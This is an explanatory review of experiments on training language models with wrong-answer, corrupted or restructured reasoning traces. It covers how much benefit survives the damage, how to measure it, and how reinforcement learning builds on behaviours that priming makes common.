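# Can language models learn a reasoning skill from its structure alone, when the content is wrong?

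## What structure and content mean in a reasoning example

Language models that solve mathematics or programming problems usually write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A cheap way to make a model better at such problems is to collect traces from a stronger model and train the weaker one to reproduce them. Developers normally throw out every trace that ends in a wrong answer before training, but a model trained only on these rejected traces can also get better at finding right answers. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported this for a model with 32 billion parameters, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported it for several smaller models.

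Both groups concluded that models learn mainly from the structure of a reasoning trace and much less from its content. Structure is the kinds of step a trace contains, their order, and how they refer to one another. Content is the numbers, facts and inferences in those steps, and the final answer.

### How a model learns from a trace

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) that might come next. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of some chosen example texts become more probable. For a question x and a target text made of the tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T, training minimises the loss

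L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over all T tokens. Suppose the target contains "30 − 25 = 5". If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 at that point, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and training pushes harder. Had the example read "30 − 25 = 7", training would raise the probability of "7" in just the same way, because nothing in the formula refers to truth. Nor does the final answer carry any special weight. The traces in the main experiments of Yu and colleagues average 1,337 tokens, and the answer is a handful of those.

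Distillation is SFT on text written by another model, usually a stronger one. In the standard recipe, the stronger model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and only the matches go into the training set. This filter also shifts the training set toward easier problems, because the stronger model fails more often on hard ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on a competition mathematics exam after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces, against 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. The comparison does not isolate correctness, because the filtered set was also less than half the size and had lost a disproportionate share of the long traces on difficult problems.

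In reinforcement learning (RL), as used here, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from target text, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Such training can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. The reasoning steps earn no reward, whether sound or faulty. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, a faulty trace that reached the right answer counted the same as a sound one. Developers often prepare a model for RL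 with a short round of SFT, a step called priming.

### One puzzle and its damaged copies

Several of the experiments use Countdown, a puzzle from the numbers round of a British television game show. The research version gives three or four numbers and a target, and the solver must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. It demands search but almost no knowledge, and a program can check any answer. One of the examples that Gandhi and colleagues give has the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32. A correct trace might run:

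> 32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 with the 4 to spare. First goal: make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Try 25 + 3 = 28, then 30 − 28 = 2. That is not 8. Go back and take 25 from 30 instead: 30 − 25 = 5. Now 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4

This text contains all four of the reasoning behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues study. The opening sentence uses backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works towards the given numbers. "First goal: make 8" sets a subgoal. "That is not 8" is verification, which checks a result against the intended one. "Go back and take 25 from 30 instead" is backtracking, which means dropping an approach that has failed. None of these behaviours is specific to arithmetic, so one might hope that a model could learn them from examples whose arithmetic is wrong.

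A wrong-answer trace is one that a model wrote in earnest and that ends in an incorrect answer. The damage can be tiny:

> … Now 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target. Answer: 30 − 25 + 3 × 4

Without the brackets the expression equals 17, so a checker rejects the answer, although every step before it is sound. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, show two real attempts by the same model at a counting problem whose answer is 9. The first attempt counted the same three possibilities three times and reached 9 by luck. The second divided the problem into the right cases but counted 6 ways to choose two things from three, when there are only 3, and answered 15. The usual filter would keep the first attempt and discard the second.

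They also read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from the first model and seven from the second. They read ten correct-answer traces from each model too, and the reasoning was wrong in four from the first and two from the second. Forty traces is a small sample, but it is enough to show that whether the final answer is correct is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is.

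A corrupted trace starts out correct, and researchers then damage it on purpose. Li and colleagues replaced digits at random. With roughly a third of its digits replaced, the Countdown trace becomes:

> 32 is 6 × 4, so I need 8 with the 1 to spare. First goal: make 5 from 25, 70 and 3. Try 25 + 9 = 48, then 30 − 23 = 2. That is not 0. Go back and take 85 from 30 instead: 36 − 25 = 5. Now 7 + 3 = 8, and 2 × 4 = 92, which is the target. Answer: (30 − 45 + 3) × 4

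The corrupted example keeps every word and the order of the steps, but the arithmetic no longer works. It also loses a link between steps. In the original, one sum gives 28 and the next sum uses it, but here that number has become 48 in one place and 23 in the other. Because steps refer to each other partly through their numbers, heavy corruption of the content also damages the structure.

Other kinds of error leave those links alone. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, altered one equation in a trace and then recalculated everything after it. If the solver adds 25 to 30 where it should subtract, the trace continues 55 + 3 = 58 and 58 × 4 = 232, which is wrong but hangs together. They imitated six kinds of mistake that they had found in a small model's own failures:

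- a miscalculation
- a number from nowhere
- the wrong operation
- the right kind of number in the wrong place
- a superfluous step
- a forgotten step

Some versions of the examples paired a wrong trace with the correct answer, and others paired a correct trace with a wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues had a model invent false mathematics. One problem was to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons, and the model's trace multiplied by the square root of 24. "Wrong content" can thus mean a missing pair of brackets, one error carried through the later steps, random digits or made-up rules, and a result about one of these may not hold for the others.

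Shuffling does the reverse of digit corruption:

> Go back and take 25 from 30 instead: 30 − 25 = 5. First goal: make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Now 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target. That is not 8. 32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 with the 4 to spare. Try 25 + 3 = 28, then 30 − 28 = 2. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4

All the sums are correct and the trace contains phrases for all four behaviours, but it starts by backtracking before anything has been tried. Li and colleagues made this change to the exploratory part of each trace and left the written solution after it intact. They also deleted steps and replaced steps with ones from other traces.

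In a swapped trace the steps stay whole and in order but belong to another problem. Here the working comes from a puzzle with the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target 57:

> Start with the largest number: 86 − 50 = 36. Then 36 + 63 = 99, and 99 − 42 = 57, which is the target. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4

When a trace is taken from a different question, its structure and content are both intact in the ordinary sense, but it no longer matches the question, a fault that neither word quite covers. Valmeekam and colleagues built their training sets from such mismatched traces, using mazes instead of number puzzles, and kept the correct final answer for the original maze. Their models therefore still saw a right answer to every question, unlike models trained on wrong-answer traces.

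The most drastic reduction is the form-only trace, which Misra and colleagues used to prime a model before RL. It swaps the puzzle for a trivial sum and keeps the layout:

> (reasoning begins) The sum of 25 and 30 is 55. (reasoning ends) Answer: 55

The researchers also made an incorrect version, in which the sum of 25 and 30 might be 4. A model can learn from either version that the working goes between two markers and the answer follows. It cannot learn to backtrack or set a subgoal, because neither version shows how.

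### Measuring how much of the benefit survives

To judge a flawed training set one needs three accuracies: that of the model before training (base), after training on correct examples (correct), and after training on flawed ones (flawed). The retained gain is

retained gain = (flawed − base) / (correct − base)

Suppose a model scores 50% before training, 60% after training on correct examples and 57% after training on flawed ones. The flawed examples produced 7 of the 10 points gained from correct examples, a retained gain of 70%. Dividing the two final accuracies gives 57/60, or 95%, which makes the flawed examples look far more effective. The ratio would also be 95% if the model had started at 10%, although the flawed examples would then have produced 47 of the 50 points. A model that started at 50% and learned nothing from the flawed examples would still have a ratio of 83%.

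Published figures show the same gap. Yu and colleagues report a ratio of 97.7% and a retained gain of 94.7% on their mathematics tests. For the wrong-answer model of Li and colleagues, the ratio is 95% but the retained gain is only about 73%. The 73% assumes a base score of 54.2%, the mean of the four test results in their table. The table gives the average as 56.7%, which would lower the retained gain to 67%. Retained gain is also unstable when correct examples help only a little, because the denominator is small and a few test questions either way can push the result below zero or above 100%.

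Accuracy on a single try also hides whether a model is unable to solve a problem or merely unreliable at it. For that, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the expression used in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). A model that solves a puzzle one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@32 of 81%. In practice one draws n samples, at least as many as k, counts the c correct ones and computes

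pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. The result is then averaged over problems. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator with the code-writing model Codex, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts. If training lifts pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k where it was, the likeliest reading is elicitation: the model could already solve those problems and now does so more often. A rise at large k as well points towards a new skill, though with enough tries lucky guesses begin to count too.

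### The competing explanations

There are at least six explanations for why examples with wrong content can appear to teach reasoning, and several could be true together. Yu and colleagues hold that distillation teaches reusable ways of organising knowledge the model already has, and that the model mostly doesn't learn the errors in the examples. Misra and colleagues argue that SFT teaches the form of a worked answer and RL finds reasoning that earns the reward, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' success in priming a model with incorrect solutions. A third explanation, elicitation, is that the examples bring out a skill the model already had, much as examples in a prompt can help even when their labels are wrong, a 2022 finding discussed in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026). Chandra and colleagues argue that wrong traces help because a model wrote them, so they resemble the student's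 own output, and because many of their steps are right. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from their swapped traces that the steps need not mean anything to a human reader to improve the answers. The sixth explanation is that correct content does matter, but many tests are too lenient to show it. On Countdown, where one mistake makes the answer wrong, the smallest Gemma model that Chandra and colleagues trained reached 36% with correct-answer traces and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

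## The case that models learn the behaviour and not the errors

Yu and colleagues call their view the Behavioral Hypothesis. They divide a reasoning trace into factual knowledge (the rules, the conditions of the problem and the individual calculations) and reasoning behaviour (breaking a problem down, linking one inference to the next and sustaining a long derivation). They argue that a student model already has much of the knowledge but lacks the habit of using it in a long and orderly way, and that distillation teaches this habit. On this view, a trace still demonstrates the habit when an error in one calculation makes its final answer wrong.

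Their example is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. A correct trace rewrites each factor as (n + 1)/n, starting from n = 1, to get 2/1 × 3/2 × … × 502/501, which cancels to 502. A wrong-answer trace takes the same steps but starts from n = 2, so it gets 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 503/502, which cancels to 503/2.

The training loss gives some reason to expect a model to learn those shared moves rather than the errors. Thousands of traces include the step of writing a pattern out before simplifying it, so training pushes the model towards that step again and again. The mistakes vary, with a wrong index in one trace and a lost minus sign in another, so they push the model in directions that have little in common. This argument depends on the errors being scattered, because if the teacher made the same mistake everywhere, the model would presumably learn it too.

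Li and colleagues, who reached a similar view in February 2025, also argue from how few parameters need training. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, here fewer than 5% of the total. Earlier work had found LoRA poor at instilling new knowledge, but with 7,000 traces it did about as well as training the whole model. LoRA scored 40.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 33.3% for full training, and the two methods were within about a point of each other on three other mathematics tests. Li and colleagues infer that models learn patterns of reasoning from the traces more than they learn facts. This evidence is indirect, because a small update would also be enough to change a model's style or format.

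### Changing content and structure separately

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student, an open Alibaba model that already follows instructions and solves many competition problems. They took 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. They trained one copy of the student on the unaltered traces and another on each damaged version, with the same settings throughout. For the wrong-answer condition, they used about the same number of QwQ traces that had ended in a wrong answer.

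The other content changes started from the correct traces. The researchers replaced 20% to 100% of the digits with random ones. They also removed some or all of the phrases that signal reflection, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". To change the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, was checked or otherwise broke off. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced a third, two thirds or all of the steps, taking the replacements from correct traces for other problems.

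The table gives the average over four mathematics tests, with the retained gain worked out from the recalculated base score of 54.2%.

| Change to the training traces | Average accuracy (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 | 0% |
| Correct traces, unchanged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 85% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
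| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 | −424% |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3 | 67% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9 | 97% |
| 100% of keywords removed | 63.0 | 72% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 25% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 67% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | −5% |
| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5 | −38% |
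| 33% of steps replaced | 63.7 | 78% |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | −18% |
| 100% of steps replaced | 44.5 | −79% |

Damaging a third of the steps reduced the benefit about as much as wrong answers did. Damaging two thirds of the steps removed most or all of the benefit, while replacing 70% of the digits left nearly two thirds of it.

Length could also explain these results, because longer answers give a model more room to search. This fits the effect of deleting steps. The student trained on traces with every exploratory step deleted wrote about 600 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 13,000 for the student trained on intact traces. But length does not explain the effects of replacing or shuffling steps. The student trained with two thirds of the steps replaced still wrote nearly 13,000 tokens per AIME problem, with slightly more reflective phrases than usual, and scored below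 the untrained model. The student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote 18,000 tokens, and more than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These students had learned to write reflective phrases but not to use them to reconsider their work. Removing all the reflective phrases from the training traces lowered scores only about as much as wrong answers did, so the words themselves seem to matter little.

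Li and colleagues also trained the student on short solutions from a public collection. Its average score fell to 43.8%, ten points below where it started. Good content without the exploration is therefore not enough, although part of the drop may have occurred because the solutions had a different author.

Replacing steps in a trace with steps from other problems doesn't test structure alone, because it changes the content as well as the order. A step from a combinatorics problem may end up in a geometry solution, with unrelated numbers and an unrelated topic. Shuffling keeps every step with its own question, and it did less harm than replacement.

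### How far the headline holds

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that wrong answers lower the score by only 3.2 percentage points, which sounds like a smaller loss than keeping 73% of the gain. That percentage depends on a recalculated base score of 54.2%, which is supported by the same figure appearing in the paper's passage on the amount of training data. Using 54.2% instead of the printed 56.7% also changes the result for shuffled traces. Full shuffling seems to leave the model slightly worse than no training if the base score is 56.7%, but about two points better with the correct figure.

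The 3.2-point difference is weak evidence because most of it comes from three AIME problems. The student solved 12 of the 30 problems on AIME after training on correct traces and 9 after training on wrong-answer traces. That is a difference of 10 points on AIME, which contributes 2.5 points to the difference in the four-test average. The other three tests together contribute less than one point. The introduction's main contrast also depends on a few AIME problems. The score fell by 3.3 points (one problem) with half the digits corrupted and by 13.3 points (four problems) with two thirds of the steps shuffled.

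The scores are all multiples of one problem in thirty, as they would be if the student answered each problem once. In that case, luck in sampling can produce a standard deviation of up to nine points for a model that solves about 35% of 30 problems. The keyword results also look noisy. Removing half the keywords appears to lower scores by 3.6 points less than removing a fifth of them, which makes little sense as a real effect and is larger than the entire reported loss from wrong answers. The true loss from wrong answers could be close to nothing or twice what the paper reports. The evidence that heavy structural damage lowers scores is stronger, because the losses run from 9 to 22 points and appear on all four tests.

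The digit experiment needs a different interpretation from the one in the paper. If a share q of the digits is random, the original digit appears with probability (1 − q) + q/10, and each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability q/10. The original digit gets the extra q/10 because one random digit in ten happens to be right. At 70% corruption, the right digit has a probability of 37% and each wrong digit 7%. To the extent that the student can infer the original digit from the question and the surrounding text, the right digit is still its best prediction, by a factor of about five. At 100% corruption, every digit has a probability of 10%, so the digits carry no information.

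This would explain why accuracy barely changes when up to 70% of the numbers are corrupted but collapses to 2.7% when all of them are. At 70%, the training set still contains some correct arithmetic, and models trained on enough examples can average out random errors. The experiment therefore shows that the student can tolerate random errors, but not that it can learn without correct numbers.

Even the collapse is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues left the written solution at the end of each trace unchanged when they altered the structure, but they do not say that they did so when they corrupted the digits. The student trained on written solutions alone scored 49.5%, so a score of 2.7% suggests that the solutions were corrupted too. If so, the student learned to write random digits as its final answer, and the test could not detect any backtracking or checking it also learned. The result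 with 70% of digits corrupted would then be more impressive, because only about 5% of the examples would have kept a three-digit answer intact.

The comparison is uneven because every trace with damaged structure still ended in a correct worked solution, while the traces with damaged digits may not have. Heavy structural damage hurt performance despite that advantage, which strengthens the finding that order and continuity matter.

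*Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version published in November 2025, makes a weaker claim than the earlier version. It drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!", and its abstract says that training on incorrect content "still leads to significant performance gains", where the earlier abstract said that content has minimal impact. It also says that each model was trained only once, and that results from a few thousand traces may not carry over to large-scale distillation. But a graph that stops at 70% corruption has replaced the full table, so the collapse at 100% no longer appears, and the base average is still wrong.

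### A larger test with the same set of problems

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues repeated the wrong-answer comparison on a large enough scale to remove much of this doubt. They had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each with its extended thinking mode switched off. A program sorted the 48,000 attempts into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They then trained four student models on each set separately and tested them on five collections of mathematics problems, drawing 16 answers to every problem, which gives 480 attempts on AIME instead of 30.

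| Student | Untrained (%) | Correct traces (%) | Wrong-answer traces (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

These figures are for the standard training loss. The overall retained gain of 94.7% also includes results from a second loss function, under which all four students kept between 94% and 99% of the gain.

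Llama is the exception in the table, and its gap is probably not sampling noise, since it is widest in percentage points on the largest test. On that set of 2,000 problems, Llama scored 59.8% after training on correct traces and 54.6% after wrong ones, while the two larger Qwen students showed almost no difference. Llama is also the only one of the four students that had already been trained to follow instructions, as had the student of Li and colleagues, which kept 73% of its gain. A model without that training may fail a test partly because it rambles or never states its answer in the expected form. Traces of either kind can fix that, which would push the retained gain towards 100% whatever the student learned about reasoning. Two models are too few to establish this pattern, and Llama kept 95% of its gain under the second loss function.

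The students also improved outside mathematics, although they trained only on mathematical problems. Averaged over tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 27.4% to 37.3% with correct traces and to 38.9% with wrong ones. Llama rose from 25.7% to 32.2% with correct traces and to 31.3% with wrong ones. For each of the other two students, the two kinds of training gave scores within half a point of each other. On AIME 2026, an exam held after the release of all four models, the average rose from 1.3% to 5.5% with correct traces and to 5.6% with wrong ones, so memorised test answers cannot explain the result.

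Yu and colleagues also varied the source of the traces. When Google's Gemma3-12B wrote them, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 38.5% in mathematics with correct traces and 38.4% with wrong ones. They then switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3-4B, a check that matters more for the debate about structure. With that mode off, Qwen3-4B writes fairly direct solutions, whereas the traces that Li and colleagues used were full of false starts. Turning it on produced traces with many more words such as "wait" and "maybe". Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% with the correct traces and 44.4% with the wrong ones, which therefore retained 92% of the gain.

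### Whether the students took in the errors

If training on wrong answers made a model memorise them, the damage should be greatest on the problems in the training set. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the students on those problems again. Qwen3-4B-Base had solved 13.1% of them before training. After three passes through only wrong-answer traces, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones.

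Part of the reason may be that there was often no single error to memorise. The wrong-answer set contains more than eight traces per problem on average, and each can be wrong in a different way. The result rules out wholesale copying of wrong answers under these conditions, but a training set that repeated the same mistake would be a harder test.

The next experiment removed new answers from the training set as far as possible. The researchers had two larger students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, attempt about 17,000 problems eight times each, and kept only the problems that a student had solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for one student and 643 for the other. They then sampled many traces for each problem to match the size of the earlier training set. The students gained about as much from problems they could already solve as from 3,000 problems chosen at random. They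 cannot have been learning the answers, but they could still have learned new methods from the teacher's solutions, because a model can solve a problem without knowing every way to solve it.

The variety of the training problems also mattered little. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% after training on correct traces, whether they came from 500 problems with 128 attempts at each or 16,000 problems with four attempts at each. Training on science questions raised its mathematics score to 44.6% with correct traces and 43.7% with wrong ones, slightly more than mathematics traces did. If the gains came mostly from facts and techniques in the examples, the subject and the number of problems should have made more difference.

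The untrained students' results fit the idea that they had knowledge they could not use reliably. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was correct on 6.9% of attempts, but its pass@16 was 50.5%. Training on wrong-answer traces raised these figures to 25.9% and 56.1%.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether wrong traces help when correct ones are scarce. Trained on 512 correct traces alone, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 20.4%. Adding 2,560 wrong-answer traces raised this to 26.4%, and the benefit shrank as the supply of correct traces grew. The student made 15 passes through each training set, so the larger one also gave it about six times as much training. The comparison shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding none, but it doesn't show what 2,560 more correct traces would have done.

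### What a wrong-answer trace still contains

The larger experiment fixes most of the statistical weaknesses in the earlier one. It uses four students instead of one, many more answers per test problem (sixteen), several subjects and two more sources of traces. Sampling more answers does not remove the variation between training runs, but luck is unlikely to explain similar results across so many conditions.

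The two training sets still differ in ways other than correctness. The wrong-answer set is 16% larger. Its problems also tend to be harder, and if harder problems make better training material, this could hide some of the harm done by the errors. The good results from easy problems suggest that difficulty matters little here. A cleaner design would use one correct and one wrong trace for each problem.

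A more basic limit is that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. In the product example above, every step except the choice of starting number is sound, including the cancelling. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the wrong traces are nearly correct, because a competent teacher wrote them and a program judged only the final answer. They limit their conclusion to localised flaws and exclude "a complete collapse of reasoning". They also call for a finer classification of errors that separates arithmetic slips from invalid arguments and irrelevant rambling.

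These results therefore show that students tolerate the kind of errors a competent model makes. They do not show that structure alone is enough, because the students may have learned from the many correct steps instead. The experiment that corrupted 100% of the digits came closest to removing the numerical content from the structure. Performance collapsed, but the result is ambiguous.

The comparison of internal states has a similar gap. Yu and colleagues fed the same solutions to several versions of Qwen3-4B and measured how alike their internal representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The students trained on the teacher's correct traces and on its wrong traces had nearly identical representations, and each scored only about 0.4 against the untrained model. But a student trained on correct solutions from a public collection also scored about 0.4 against the student trained on the teacher's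 correct traces. The similarity between the first two students may therefore reflect the teacher's writing style as much as a shared way of reasoning.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests that incorrect answers still teach reasoning. Besides the exam result already mentioned, it reports that the student scored 53.3% on a second competition exam after training on all 1,000 traces and 33.3% after training on only the 421 correct ones. Differences in the quantity and difficulty of the traces confound both comparisons. The student was also already a reasoning model, and the training was meant to make it think less on easy problems. It had scored 73.3% on the first exam before this training, and both training sets lowered that score, so the gap between them reflects a difference in how much ability the student kept while learning to be brief. On the second exam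 it had scored 40.0% before this training, so only the full set improved its score.

### Which parts of a trace carry the behaviour

If students learn behaviour, it should be possible to locate that behaviour in a trace. The second loss function that Yu and colleagues tried offers a clue. The standard loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and the alternative is −p. Both push the model in the same direction, but the standard loss pushes 1/p times as hard. The difference is slight for a token that the student already gives a probability of 0.9, but it is a factor of 100 for a token with a probability of 0.01.

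The gentler loss worked better on short, simple solutions, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.9% with it and 19.9% with the standard loss. It worked worse on the long traces from thinking mode. There, the same student's score fell from 46.4% with the standard loss to 17.0% with the gentler one, and its responses grew to about 29,000 tokens on average, twice the usual length. The other three students in this comparison also did worse with the gentler loss on long traces, by 5 to 8 points.

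Yu and colleagues explain this by the gentler loss barely training the student on tokens that are hard to predict. In a long trace, these include the points where the reasoning changes approach or stops, so the student ends up unable to finish its reasoning. The explanation is plausible, though errors are also hard to predict, and the standard loss trains the student just as strongly on those. Even so, under the standard loss, wrong-answer traces from thinking mode did nearly as well as correct ones (44.4% against 46.5%). The benefit of emphasising the turning points evidently outweighed the harm of emphasising the errors.

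Another way to find the important parts of a trace is to remove some of them. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) took a set of 1,000 traces and cut the middle out of the long ones, keeping the first 100 and last 100 steps. They counted each paragraph as a step, and the cut removed about 20% of the text. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student that Li and colleagues had used, averaged 75.2% over three tests when trained on the two ends, 73.5% on complete traces, and 70.9% on the same number of steps chosen at random. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 64.5% with the two ends, 63.9% with complete traces and 58.2% with random steps.

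The small advantage over complete traces comes almost entirely from AIME and may not be real. The loss from random deletion is larger, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that scattered gaps do harm. In the new experiment, one large gap did not. A trace can jump from an early attempt to the closing stretch, provided the steps within each remaining part are consecutive. A student model therefore doesn't need an unbroken chain from question to answer, which is a weaker requirement than the phrase "structure is the key" suggests. The cut was also mild, since the traces averaged 234 steps and any with 200 or fewer stayed whole.

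Hwang and colleagues also had three language models label the steps by function. Planning was concentrated at the beginning and conclusions at the end. The middle was mostly deduction, and 14% of its steps were backtracking. The end had almost as much backtracking (13%) and more verification than the middle. Cutting the middle therefore removed many examples of these behaviours but left plenty for the student to learn from.

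Shortening the traces in a different way lowered scores sharply. Hwang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite the traces at about half their length, keeping every essential step and the logical structure. The average score fell from 73.5% to 60.1%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rewriter, it fell to 49.6%, and the AIME score was 17.8%, close to the 16.7% that Li and colleagues had measured for the same student without any training. If the rewriters followed their instructions, most of the benefit was lost even though the essential content was kept. This agrees with the claim that students learn from the way a trace proceeds, including its hesitations and repetitions. It also shows that "structure" is a loose word for what they learn, because an outline of the same argument in the same order was not a good substitute. The change of wording may also have caused some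 of the drop.

The benefit of cutting the middle also depended on the student model's general knowledge. On the set of 1,000 traces, only models that scored above roughly 60 to 65% on general-knowledge tests did better with shortened traces than with complete ones. Hwang and colleagues think that only stronger models know enough to fill in the missing steps.

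## The case that form comes first and reward supplies the rest

In the experiments above, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the last training the student received. When RL follows, the model may unlearn the errors from its examples. Misra and colleagues rely on this when they assign form to SFT and reasoning to RL. Gandhi and colleagues similarly argue that examples of a reasoning behaviour such as backtracking need only make it common enough for the model to try, and that RL then strengthens it wherever it leads to right answers.

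If this is right, errors in the examples should do little lasting harm, because the examples play no further part once RL begins.

### Why a behaviour must appear before reward can strengthen it

RL changes a model so as to raise the average reward of the attempts it writes. If R(y) is the reward for an attempt y at a question x, the gradient of that average is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ]

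where E stands for the average over attempts sampled from the model, and ∇ log p_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. SFT uses the same term. In the comparison that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) draws between the methods, SFT takes its texts from a fixed set and gives them all the same weight, whereas RL takes its texts from the model and lets the reward set the weight. An attempt that the model never writes has no term in the average, so it gets no credit however good it would have been.

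The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the kind of RL in most of the experiments below. The model writes a group of G attempts at each question, and attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in a group of eight is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the right attempt has a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the group leaves the model unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with k right attempts out of G, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For groups of eight, this factor is 0 with no right attempts, 0.33 with one, and a maximum of 0.5 with four.

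If a behaviour occurs in a share q of attempts, it appears at least once in a group of eight with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸.

| Share of attempts with the behaviour | Share of groups of eight with at least one case |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |

Priming that raises a behaviour from 0.1% to 10% of attempts makes it appear in about 70 times as many groups. But even a rare behaviour will turn up occasionally in a long run. Gandhi and colleagues ran RL for 250 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and four attempts per puzzle, so a behaviour at 0.1% would have appeared in roughly 250 of 64,000 groups.

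It also has to pay. Suppose that at some point in a puzzle the model either backtracks, with probability q, or carries on. Let a be the chance of a right answer after backtracking and b the chance after carrying on, so the average reward is qa + (1 − q)b. A language model computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. With two options this gives q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the scores, and the gradient with respect to z is

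q(1 − q)(a − b)

The product of the first two factors is 0.09 at q = 10% and about 0.001 at q = 0.1%, so the push towards backtracking is about 90 times weaker at the lower q. If backtracking does worse than carrying on, a − b is negative and RL makes backtracking rarer.

The original examples affect this expression only through *q* and *a*. Examples with wrong sums may raise *q* as much as correct ones do. But if they also teach the model to backtrack at the wrong moment or misjudge its own checks, *a* will be lower and RL will have less to reinforce. Much of the disagreement over wrong content in priming is about how far *a* falls.

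Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how often groups give no training signal. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with four attempts per problem. In one run, 69% of the logged groups were all right or all wrong, and most of those were all wrong. Across seven runs, the average accuracy was 28.4%, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. With eight attempts per problem, it reached 81.7%.

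Groups in which every attempt fails can still be useful for training. When Nie and colleagues gave every wrong attempt a fixed weight of −1, even in groups with no right attempt, accuracy with four attempts per problem reached 73.8%. But such a penalty only makes the failed attempts less probable, which favours everything else the model might have written without singling out a behaviour that would help.

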